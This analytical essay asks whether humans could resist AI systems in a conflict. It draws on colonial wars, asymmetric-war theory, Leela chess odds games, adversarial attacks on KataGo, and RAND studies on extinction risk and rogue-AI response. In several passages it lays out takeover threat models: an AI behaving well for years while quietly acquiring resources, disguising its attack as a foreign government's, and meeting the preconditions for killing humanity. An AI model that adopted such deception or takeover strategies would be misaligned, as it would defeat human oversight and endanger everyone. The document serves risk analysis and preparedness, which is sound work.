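By the late nineteenth century, the gap in weapons could be so large that allies and diplomacy hardly mattered. At Omdurman, near Khartoum, in September 1898, about 25,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops under Herbert Kitchener faced some 50,000 followers of the Khalifa, the ruler of Sudan. Kitchener had machine guns, modern rifles, artillery and gunboats. Within a few hours his army killed roughly 10,000 men and lost about 50. The Khalifa's men fought with great courage for their own country, but this made almost no difference to the result. Kitchener's army was half the size of the Khalifa's and had one two-hundredth as many deaths, so by Lanchester's square law each of his soldiers was some 400 times as effective as each of the Khalifa's.

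Nineteen years earlier, at Isandlwana in southern Africa, about 20,000 Zulus armed mostly with spears overran a British camp and killed more than 1,300 of its roughly 1,800 men. The British had rifles and two field guns, but their commander had split his force and left the camp unfortified. That same night, a few miles away at Rorke's Drift, about 150 men behind improvised barricades held off at least 3,000 Zulus. The weapons were the same in both fights, so preparation seems to explain most of the difference. Britain then sent reinforcements and destroyed the Zulu kingdom within six months.

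Ethiopia defeated an Italian army at Adwa in March 1896. Emperor Menelik II brought around 100,000 men against fewer than 18,000 under Italian command, killed about 6,000 of them, and forced Italy to recognise Ethiopia's independence. Menelik had bought rifles and artillery from Europe, some from Italy itself, so Adwa is a weaker example of primitive arms beating modern ones than people often suppose. Ethiopia was poorer and less industrial than Italy, but it had closed most of the gap in weapons. Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas, and conquered the country in under a year.

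All three peoples had some success. The Sudanese captured Khartoum in 1885, and Britain left them alone for more than a decade before Kitchener arrived. Numbers, surprise or an enemy's carelessness can win a battle for the weaker side, but it usually can't win the war unless the stronger side gives up.

### Why strong sides stop

The political scientist Andrew Mack (1975) argued in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* that great powers lose such wars because they have less at stake than their opponents. A great power fighting far from home does not risk its own survival, so its people weigh the war against everything else they want. If victory doesn't come quickly, the public or the elite divides, and withdrawal becomes more likely. Invasion unites the weaker side and makes its people willing to make almost any sacrifice. The United States withdrew from Vietnam and France from Algeria, despite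 overwhelming military superiority.

Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, objects that a state's power is a poor guide to how much it cares about winning. Britain fought two tiny Boer republics in South Africa as if its empire were at stake, because it believed that losing would endanger the sea route to India. Mack's theory also doesn't explain why some unequal wars are short and others long, or why weak sides would win more often in one century than in another.

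To test a different theory, Arreguín-Toft needed a definition of inequality that he could apply to two centuries of wars. He multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because great powers have commitments elsewhere. A war counted as asymmetric if the stronger side still had at least five times as much power as the weaker:

(strong side's population × its armed forces) ÷ 2 ≥ 5 × (weak side's population × its armed forces)

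In 1965 the United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, while North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 troops, a ratio of about 50 to 1 by this formula. The formula leaves out technology, so a soldier with a machine gun counts the same as one with a spear. The result also depends on whom one counts. Britain was much stronger than its opponent in the Sudan, but Cortés's expedition would have been very weak if the rest of Spain were not counted.

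Arreguín-Toft listed 197 such wars from the early nineteenth century to 1998. The strong side won about 70 percent of them, even though he counted stalemates and unfinished wars as failures for the strong. But the strong side's share fell steadily, according to Arreguín-Toft (2005), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, a book that extends the article of the same name. The table sets that decline beside the share of wars in which the two sides used mismatched strategies:

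| Period | Wars won by the strong side | Wars with mismatched strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 88.2% | 5.9% |
| 1850–1899 | 79.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–1949 | 65.1% | 16.1% |
| 1950–late 1990s | 48.8% | 22.2% |

Arreguín-Toft explains this by dividing strategies into two kinds. Direct strategies target the enemy's army and its ability to fight, while indirect strategies target the enemy's will. The weak side's indirect strategy is guerrilla war, in which small units avoid pitched battles and wear the invader down. The strong side's is attacking civilians, which he calls barbarism. When both sides chose the same kind of strategy, nothing shielded the weak side from the other's greater power, and the strong side won 76 percent of the wars. When one was direct and the other indirect, the weak side won 63 percent. These mismatched wars also lasted longer, 4.9 years on average against 2.7,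 and he thinks the delay gives Mack's political pressures time to work.

### How much strategy explains

The effect is large, but wars with mismatched strategies were rare. They make up only 22 of the roughly 170 wars for which Arreguín-Toft had enough information, and the weak side won 14 of those 22. The weak side also won about 35 wars in which the strategies matched. Around seven in ten of the strong side's defeats therefore happened in wars where his theory predicts it would win.

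Strategy also explains little of the trend. Between the first period and the last, the share of mismatched wars rose by about 16 percentage points. If a mismatch cuts the strong side's chance of winning from 76 to 37 percent, that rise would lower its overall win rate by about 6 points, but the rate fell by 39. The coding is also open to some doubt, because Arreguín-Toft treats Vietnam as mismatched on balance in his text but lists it as matched in his appendix.

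Something else must have changed. Weapons are one possible explanation, since the Second World War left large stocks of machine guns, mortars and semi-automatic rifles across Asia and Africa, along with people who knew how to use them. Politics is another. MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, found that governments fighting colonial insurgencies were significantly more likely to lose after 1918, and argued that colonial rule had lost its international legitimacy. If MacDonald is right, weak sides did better partly because strong sides and their neighbours changed their views of what was acceptable. It would then be a mistake to expect the same trend against an opponent that didn't share those views.

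The figures may also overstate how often the weaker side wins. Arreguín-Toft includes only wars that killed about 1,000 people a year in battle, which leaves out peoples that surrendered at once or were too small to fight on that scale. In the wars that remain, the weaker side probably had some reason to think fighting was worthwhile.

### A strong side that cannot go home

France could withdraw from Algeria without risking its own survival, but digital minds that lost a war for the world's data centres would probably face shutdown. They would have as much at stake as humans, so the weaker side would lose the advantage in will that Mack describes. His reasoning might apply again once the digital minds had secured their own power supply and factories, because hunting down the last humans in the mountains could then take more effort than it was worth to them. Those humans would survive but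 have no say over most of the planet.

A digital side might also have no voters to grow tired of casualties, and few casualties if it could restore its members from saved copies. Judging by human governments, this matters less than one might expect. Authoritarian states can hide bad news and ignore their dead, yet Arreguín-Toft notes that they do not win wars more often than democracies. He blames this partly on wasteful command economies and on soldiers who desert or turn on officers who place little value on their lives. Copies of a single loyal mind might not desert or rebel in this way.

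Restraint is probably the most important difference. Guerrillas leave their homes and families in the enemy's hands, so their strategy works only against an enemy that will not kill everyone. In March 1900, after losing their first capital, the Boer commanders were almost evenly split over whether to surrender, and in the end chose guerrilla war because they trusted in British civility. The British then moved civilians into concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, and the Boers lost. The Russians defeated mountain fighters in the Caucasus by cutting down Chechnya's forests until Russian heavy artillery could get through. In Vietnam the Americans looked for the level of losses at which the North would give up. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, concluded in 1967 that reaching it would have meant virtual genocide. Arreguín-Toft argues that barbarism backfires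 on anyone who wants lasting political control, as torture did on the French in Algeria. A side that wanted land and electricity without the people would not have that reason to hold back.

Even weak alignment could therefore matter. A digital mind that cared about humans only a little might still refuse to kill civilians on a large scale, and guerrilla campaigns depend on that restraint. They also depend on outlasting the enemy. Guerrillas give up territory to gain time, because invaders have usually tired first, but opponents who were improving quickly would be stronger after each year of delay.

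### What conquerors needed from the conquered

The conquistador cases are imperfect guides for a different reason. Cortés wanted subjects, because an empire without people to pay tribute and work the mines was worth little to the Spaniards. They treated the people of Mexico brutally but did not want to be rid of them. Digital minds would need humans in this way only while their independence was low, and the history of empires offers almost no evidence about what would happen after that.

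Shared biology limited the Spaniards as well. They needed food and could be wounded, so the people of Tenochtitlán could besiege them in a palace until they had to flee. Digital minds would not get hungry, but they would need data centres with a steady supply of electricity, cooling and spare parts. Cortés's men could live off the land for two years because they ate what the locals ate. A data centre can't do that, so in this respect the difference in biology favours humans.

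Humans would also be better informed than the Incas were. Atahualpa had no way to learn what Cortés had done in Mexico ten years before, but anyone can now read about both conquests and about how an AI might imitate them. Developers also build AI systems themselves and can, imperfectly and to some extent, inspect their thoughts and test them in advance, which the Incas could not do with Pizarro. But digital minds will have read the same histories, and warnings won't help much if people disagree about whether to believe them.

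### Humans and chimpanzees

The comparison with chimpanzees involves no war. There were perhaps a million wild chimpanzees in 1900, and there are now probably fewer than 300,000. People cleared their forests, hunted them and passed on diseases, mostly without intending to wipe them out and often in breach of laws that protect them. Chimpanzees are physically stronger than people, but they could not have prevented any of this or even understood it. On this view, humans facing far more capable digital minds should expect to be defeated in the same way, losing the space they need to live as the digital minds pursue their own goals.

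This comparison is a better picture of an extreme power asymmetry than any colonial war, but it assumes that digital minds would stand as far above humans as humans stand above chimpanzees. Chimpanzees can't learn to use a rifle, whereas the Ethiopians bought thousands of them, and the people of Peru learned to destroy Spanish columns within a few years. If humans could understand and copy even part of what digital minds invented, Adwa would be the closer comparison. If they could not, they would be worse off than the Sudanese at Omdurman, because the Sudanese knew what was killing them.

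The chimpanzee comparison, like the anthill one, assumes that the stronger side neither needs the weaker nor cares much about it. People's goodwill towards chimpanzees is real but small, and the animals' decline suggests that a little goodwill may not be enough to protect the weaker side when the stronger wants the same land. This should worry anyone relying on partial alignment, which might prevent a massacre but still allow people to slowly lose everything they live on.

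The comparison with humans and chimpanzees fits worst on timing. For most of the roughly 300,000 years that modern humans have existed, they were no great threat to chimpanzees, even though their brains were much the same as today's. They became dangerous only once they had built up enough tools, knowledge and numbers to clear whole forests. Digital minds would not need as long to turn intelligence into power, since they would start with everything humans have already learned and could be copied in minutes. But they would also start on machines that humans own and can switch off, and chimpanzees never had that kind of control over humans.

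## What do handicap games against stronger machines show?

Humans have never fought a war against much more capable machines, but they have played millions of board games against them. A strong chess player can make a game against a weak one fairer by starting without one of the pieces, which is called giving odds. At knight odds the stronger side starts without one knight, and at queen odds it starts without its queen, the most powerful piece. If the weaker player then scores half the points, the missing piece has offset the gap in skill. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses odds to explain that being smarter at something means being able to win with fewer resources.

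### Elo ratings

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. An experienced amateur might have a rating of 1500 and a grandmaster, the holder of the highest title, 2500 or more. The difference d between two ratings gives the stronger player's expected score per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 800 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−800/400)), or about 0.99. This is the contest success function with a decisiveness of 1, if 800 points stand for a hundredfold advantage in force. The chess program Stockfish has a rating of about 3700, according to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. At that rating, Carlsen could expect about one point from a hundred games against Stockfish, most likely from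 two draws.

### An amateur with an extra queen

In 2023 an amateur rated roughly 1100 tried to find out how much extra material they would need to beat the chess engine Stockfish. With equal pieces, the ratings implied about a one in 1.3 million chance of winning.

| Stockfish started without | The amateur's result |
|---|---|
| a queen | won 9 games out of 10 |
| two bishops | won about half |
| a rook | won about one game in 50 |
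| a knight | lost every game |

The amateur won by avoiding obvious mistakes and trading pieces at every chance. Players usually value a queen at 9 points, a rook at 5, a bishop or knight at 3 and a pawn at 1. With an extra queen, the amateur began with 39 points against 30, an advantage of 30 percent. After trading all the bishops and knights, the amateur had 27 points against 18, an advantage of 50 percent, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with. The extra rook helped much less because a rook starts in the corner and often joins the game late. By then, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference. Humans in a conflict could have the same trouble with reserves that took too long to mobilise.

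The amateur offered the result as an answer to people who say the details of a war against advanced AI don't matter because humans would be bound to lose, like a beginner playing a grandmaster. The amateur argued that a beginner with an extra queen could beat a machine better than any grandmaster. A large enough advantage in material can beat any amount of skill at chess, but the experiment greatly overstated what a queen or two bishops are worth.

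### Why Stockfish was the wrong opponent

Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply. This works well in an even game, because a trap that a good player would see through is usually a bad move. But when Stockfish is a queen down, every move loses against perfect replies, so it doesn't favor confusing positions over simple ones, even though its opponent is more likely to make a mistake in a confusing one.

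Leela Chess Zero's developers built versions of the open-source chess program that take human error into account. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how they trained its neural network. They used games in which Leela played without a knight against another program that imitated strong human players, so it could learn which positions such players handle badly.

A change in how Leela looks ahead then made it stronger still. Leela explores a tree of possible moves and returns most often to those that look best for whichever side is to move. The longer it searches, the better the replies it expects, until it plays as cautiously as an ordinary program. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, fixed this by freezing the opponent's side of the search early on. Suppose that Leela has examined a position ten times and tried reply A six times, reply B three times and reply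 C once. From then on it assumes that the opponent will choose these replies 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time, even if a deeper search shows that only C avoids disaster. Leela's own moves still get the full benefit of the deeper search. Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with standard search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
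| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Searching 25 times as many positions made Leela worse with the standard method. The extra search helped only when Leela stopped overestimating its opponent.

The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who tunes and hosts the odds programs, points out that part of this style would work against anyone. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman (2025) argues that a side behind by 9 to 8 is better off than one behind by 5 to 4, so the side that is behind should avoid even trades. The amateur's strategy of trading while ahead follows from the same reasoning, and Stockfish did nothing to counter it.

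### Leela's results against strong players

Before 2023, Joshi notes, even the best programs could not consistently beat players with ratings above 2000 while giving odds. The best result at knight odds in matches with grandmasters at moderate speed belonged to the program Komodo, which won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10. Leela has done much better:

| Leela started without | Opponent | Speed | Leela's score |
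|---|---|---|---|
| a knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | 15 minutes | 15–3 |
| a knight | Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 60 minutes | 3.5–4.5 |
| a knight | Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | blitz | 8.5–0.5 |
| a knight | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | blitz | 14–2 |
| a rook | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | blitz | 9.5–4.5 |

In blitz, each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. Caruana was second in the world rankings at the time. Nakamura, one of the best blitz players alive, expected the extra rook to help him far more than it did. Of the four players in the table, only Benjamin won a match, and he had the most time to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that each side had an hour plus 30 seconds a move, and that Leela moved almost instantly. Benjamin won the first two games. According to Kaufman, quoted in Blass's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical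 match* (2025), the organisers let Leela search 50% more positions after the third game, and it won one and drew four of the remaining five. Kaufman acknowledged that this might be a coincidence.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes a stricter test, held there in November 2025. Nineteen strong players met at a chess club, where they could not cheat and could earn prize money for wins and draws. Each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer, with up to 12 games running at once. In the 31 games that Leela started without a rook, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166. It scored 22 points out of 31, or 71 percent, which is the result expected of a human rated 2321, about 155 points above the opposition.

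The people who beat Leela had to play almost perfectly. The website Lichess rates the accuracy of a player's moves by comparing them with Stockfish's choices, and nobody won with less than 97 percent. Some players lost with 90 to 92 percent. The humans' five wins came from trading pieces to reach endgames where their extra material was decisive. In most of the 18 losses, the human made no obvious blunder. Leela kept the position complicated and gradually reduced its disadvantage until one serious mistake by the human made the game close. It then won as the human made a series of smaller errors.

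From these games and others, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that at this slow speed a human needs a rating of about 2400 to break even with an extra rook, and about 2600 with an extra knight. A 2400 rating is the level of an international master, the title below grandmaster, and 2600 is that of a strong grandmaster. The rook estimate seems sound, although many of the players were teenagers who were probably better than their ratings. The knight estimate is less reliable because the Jerusalem event included only two games at those odds. Both estimates come from people who work on the program, but anyone can check the games.

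The same account suggests that an adult would need a rating of about 2000 to break even with two extra knights. An 1100-rated player, 900 points below that, could expect about half a point from a hundred games. The 1100-rated amateur won half the games against Stockfish in 2023 with two extra bishops, which is nearly the same advantage. Almost all of the difference comes from whether the opponent plays for mistakes.

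Odds programs have also improved quickly. When one of them, LeelaPieceOdds, first appeared, its makers expected it to be a fair match at knight odds for players with a Lichess blitz rating of around 2400. According to *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded*, a later version easily beat such players while giving them two knights.

### How much thinking time matters

Time to think helps humans about as much as an extra piece does. In blitz games at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50, Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, for a performance rating of 2909. That is nearly 600 points higher than in Jerusalem, although Leela moved quickly both times. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of time a little, because Leela's performance rating tends to rise with the strength of its opponents. Leela often allows an early draw by repetition, which weaker players accept and stronger ones refuse.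 Against the titled players in Jerusalem its rating was 2417, which would cut the gap to about 500 points.

In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela played without its queen and the human without one knight. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) reports that Leela scored over 86 percent against the strong players who tried it at three minutes a game. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games with the extra time, and only Jeffery Xiong came out ahead. Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, won by 20 to 14 after losing on his first day. The runner-up lost by 32 to 25. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second per move added over a minute to the original three. Many players found it fairly easy to draw,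 because Leela would repeat moves when it was far behind, but draws did not win the prize. Humans who only needed to avoid defeat would have had a much easier task.

The programmer Whittington (2026) objected in *Queen for Knight challenge* that blitz proves nothing, because it is too easy to overlook something when moving that fast. Kaufman accepted that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower in slow games, but replied that a strong grandmaster at blitz speed plays about as well as a 2200-rated player with half an hour. On that view, having less time amounts to having less skill, and humans in a conflict could be short of time too. An opponent that thought much faster would have reason to force them into quick decisions, and they would do better if they could slow events down.

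### Weak programs that beat a superhuman one

Leela overcame a shortage of material with skill. In the board game Go, by contrast, researchers have found very poor players that reliably beat a superhuman one. Players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and they capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs to attack a 2022 version of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

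KataGo learned by playing against itself, but Wang and colleagues trained their attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, which it could query to see how KataGo would respond to any position. The attacker first learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. After the researchers blocked this trick and repeated the training, the attacker learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late. This "cyclic attack" won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and still won 72 percent when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move. Training the attacker took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

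The attacker beats KataGo but loses even to amateurs. Elo ratings cannot describe this, because they put all players on one scale, where an amateur who beats the attacker should also beat KataGo. A player can therefore be much stronger than its opponent on average and still have a weakness that makes it lose.

Repairing the weakness has proved difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

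- KataGo's developer had added examples of the cyclic attack to its training. The improved program never lost to the original attacker, but after some retraining the attacker won 92 percent of games with only a slight variation on the old method. Another new attacker got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.
- The researchers then put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo learned to defend it. KataGo learned to beat the attackers it had already met. The last attacker still won 42 percent of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.
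- Finally, they built a Go program around a different kind of neural network, in case the original design was at fault. Cyclic attacks beat that one too.

FAR.AI, which did much of this research, reports in *Vision transformer* that the attack also works against five other superhuman Go programs. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the programs are vulnerable because they learn by self-play. A program that plays only against itself is unlikely to explore odd positions that neither side would choose.

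Extra computing power helps the defender. *Iterated adversarial training* reports that one new attack won 81 percent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions a move, but only 4 percent when it searched 4,096. In *Beyond the Board*, another attack's win rate fell from 65 percent at 4,096 positions to 27 percent at 65,536. A digital mind with plenty of hardware would presumably be harder to trick than one with little.

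The attacks are encouraging for humans, but the weakness was found by trained programs, not human players, and those programs had unlimited access to a copy of the program they were attacking. Human experts then learned the method and used it to beat superhuman programs without help from a computer. Humans could similarly use their own AI systems to look for weaknesses in hostile digital minds, and one discovery might work against every copy of a system. But humans would need a copy to practise on, and an opponent that did not learn from its defeats. KataGo's network stayed fixed while it lost hundreds of games in the same way.

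Repeated attempts have also helped people against Leela. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, the Lichess user ArnieChipmunk describes trying to steer Leela into a sharp eighteenth-century opening. After several defeats, it worked, and the extra knight was enough to win. People fighting a war would not have this advantage, because they could not replay its first week until it went well.

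Some weaknesses are also hard to exploit. Stockfish misjudges certain blocked positions in which one side has extra pieces but no way to use them, though a beginner can see that these are draws. Such positions are rare and opponents can seldom force them, so Stockfish still beats everyone. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* concludes that an AI could likewise have obvious gaps in its abilities and still win a struggle for control of the future. KataGo's weakness was more serious because its opponent could force the losing position in almost every game.

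### Where the comparison with war breaks down

In some games, skill beyond a certain point doesn't help. Anyone who has learned tic-tac-toe can draw against any opponent, however intelligent, because there are so few positions that a child can learn the right move in each. Chess has vastly more positions, so skill counts for more, though perfect players would probably still draw. Some people who expect humans to lose a war with AI extend this pattern to the real world, arguing that it offers far more possible moves than chess, so even a modest advantage in intelligence might be decisive.

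That extension is plausible for inventing things or deceiving people, but some real problems are hard for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. A mind much cleverer than any meteorologist would still struggle to forecast the weather a year ahead, and nobody can locate a submarine by reasoning alone. The blog Windows on Theory argues that better information processing brings much larger advantages in some fields than in others, and that AI might not outdo humans at running a company. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* objects to the assumption that a superintelligence could escape any situation by being clever, like the hero of a television series. Leela's games partly support this objection. Leela has won from positions that experts thought hopeless, but the best humans can still beat it if they have a large enough material advantage and enough time.

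Several features of chess protect the side with more material. The rules are fixed, so Leela cannot invent a new piece as a digital mind might invent a weapon. Both players can see the whole board, so neither can hide forces. They also take turns, so a program that decides in one second has to wait while its opponent thinks for ten minutes. In a war, it could act hundreds of times in those ten minutes. Finally, a chess player cannot recruit the opponent's pieces, whereas Cortés took Tenochtitlán largely with other people's armies.

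Other features of these games favour the more skilful side. Leela's handicap is one or two pieces, whereas an AI system that humans caught early might have a single data centre against the world's armies, and humans could cut off its power. Leela's odds programs also had a lot of practice, having played more than a million games by December 2025 on top of their training. Earlier programs were far better than any human at ordinary chess but did poorly at odds because they had not learned to play from behind. A digital mind could study human mistakes in everything people have written, but it could rehearse a takeover only in simulations, which might not predict accurately how people would react.

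Odds games also leave out preparation. Both players know about the missing piece before the first move, and the stronger player cannot delay the game until its position improves. A digital mind short of resources could behave well for years while quietly acquiring more.

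## Could humans still resist or do serious damage?

Much of the disagreement about whether humans could resist digital minds comes from people having different ideas of what losing would mean. The worst outcome is that everyone dies. Humans might also survive but lose control, so that digital minds decide what happens to them and to the planet. Even then, people might still be able to harm the digital minds by cutting power lines, damaging data centres or refusing to work.

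Loss of control is the hardest of these to recognise. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This can happen without any deaths, and people might not notice it at first. Somani and colleagues think efforts to contain an AI may fail if it gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

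### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 the US research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, were all sceptical at the start. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

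The team looked at three kinds of threat: nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that a nuclear war using every existing warhead would be a catastrophe but would most likely leave survivors who could rebuild. An engineered pandemic was a plausible route to extinction, although an AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not be enough. A deliberate effort to overheat the planet might be, if the AI could hide it from international monitors. Overall, the team found that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. An AI would need to do four things:

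- adopt human extinction as a goal
- gain control of the physical systems that create the threat
- persuade humans to help, and hide its actions for long enough to succeed
- keep operating without humans to support it.

The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these four abilities would fail. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The last requirement, which Mohseni calls independence, would protect humans for as long as digital minds needed people to run power stations. But these are requirements for extinction, and taking control would be easier. An AI that only wanted to rule would not have to find every isolated village, and it could keep human workers. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. The species would survive, but 800,000 people scattered around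 the world could not run an army or an electricity grid, so the study is much less reassuring about defeat than about extinction.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that killing everyone is difficult only while humans are in charge. An AI that had taken control would have no deadline, and it could turn people against each other, as rulers have done in many genocides. On this view, human survival would depend entirely on the AI's goals. The argument assumes that humans could never take back control. This assumption is likely to hold if the AI keeps improving and can supply itself, but less likely if it still relies on people who could stop working.

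### Power, chips and a few large sites

Until digital minds had built their own industry, the largest data centres would be conspicuous weak points. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest AI data centre it tracks is the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the roughly 800 that San Diego uses on average. The next largest are Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824. Epoch AI expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. It reports that about 80 percent of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

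Cooling and other equipment can add about a fifth to the power an Amazon site needs, so at full load New Carlisle would use some 1,240 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A site like that would be very hard to hide. Epoch AI finds and measures many of these sites partly from satellite images, sometimes estimating their power from the cooling equipment outside. The biggest targets are also growing quickly. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

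Shutting down the largest sites would leave most of the world's AI hardware running. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI estimates that the sites in its data held 26 percent of global AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026. If that share applied to the 33 to 171 million agents in Li and Bye's estimate, the remaining hardware could run about 24 to 127 million. Many of the smaller sites would be harder to find. A general blackout would stop most of them once their backup generators ran out of fuel, but it would also stop water pumps and hospitals.

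Cutting off the supply of new chips would harm digital minds more slowly. They can copy themselves in minutes, but they need hardware to run the copies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. If humans disabled a handful of factories, a population of digital minds could not grow much, although its existing chips might last for years. The loss would hurt humans' own AI systems just as badly.

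Brain emulations might be even more concentrated. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson expects most emulations to live in a few extremely dense cities, because fast minds that work together need to be close. To a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human, a message that took a tenth of a second to cross an ocean and come back would seem to take 100 seconds. Such cities would need huge supplies of power and cooling, so a few successful attacks could do great damage. Emulations that expected a war could spread out, but they would then have to put up with the delays, even if humans never attacked.

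Saved copies of AI models would be much harder to find than data centres. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, takes up one terabyte if each parameter occupies one byte. Someone could hide a copy for years on a drive the size of a phone.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Attacks on data centres would help only if humans knew which opponent they were fighting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times with different people over two months in 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. They played the president's senior national security advisers and had two hours to recommend a response to a crisis they had not prepared for.

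In the first half, participants learned of a massive cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were happening around the world, but nobody could say who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. The agents had no known motives and did not communicate.

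Participants wanted very different responses depending on who they thought was to blame:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and try to head off Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, if possible with China in it |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |

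A hostile AI could make its attack look like the work of a foreign government, and humans might then spend the first week of the war preparing to fight each other. The United States, for example, could hardly ask China for help while mobilising against it.

Some measures made sense whoever was responsible for the attack, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. Participants doubted that the government could carry out a targeted shutdown, because private companies own most of the machines and many come from abroad. Some thought that civilians might have to destroy dangerous robots themselves, while others worried that they would smash equipment needed for the recovery. In one run, participants pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the communications they needed to organise any response.

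Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI. But in the scenario, the agents had already spread around the world before anyone identified them, so the design of the exercise contributed to this pessimism. The exercise is better evidence that governments are unprepared than that humans would lose.

### Three last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers a similarly desperate situation, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens a catastrophe. Vermeer examines three ways the United States might respond alone and at short notice.

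The most destructive option for humans is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. A global attack could take well over a hundred explosions. Buildings would shield much of the equipment inside them, and nobody can know how well the method would work without trying it. The pulses might also wreck the power grids that humans depend on while leaving shielded robots intact. Worse, other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

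Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate, but there is no single point from which to do it. The United States might be able to close down the internet's directory of names, since nine of the twelve organisations that run its top level are based there, but a capable AI could use numerical addresses instead. Cutting physical connections would be more thorough. There are over 1,500 exchange points where networks meet and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private lines. Disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. It would also disrupt banking, emergency services and armed forces, and people would then have to track down the AI without the internet.

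The third response is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue needed. Others would hunt for its copies and delete them. Humans might have an advantage because they could give the hunters whole data centres, while the rogue had to steal computing power from scattered machines. But hunters with enough freedom to beat the rogue might go rogue too, and limiting them strictly to prevent this might make them lose.

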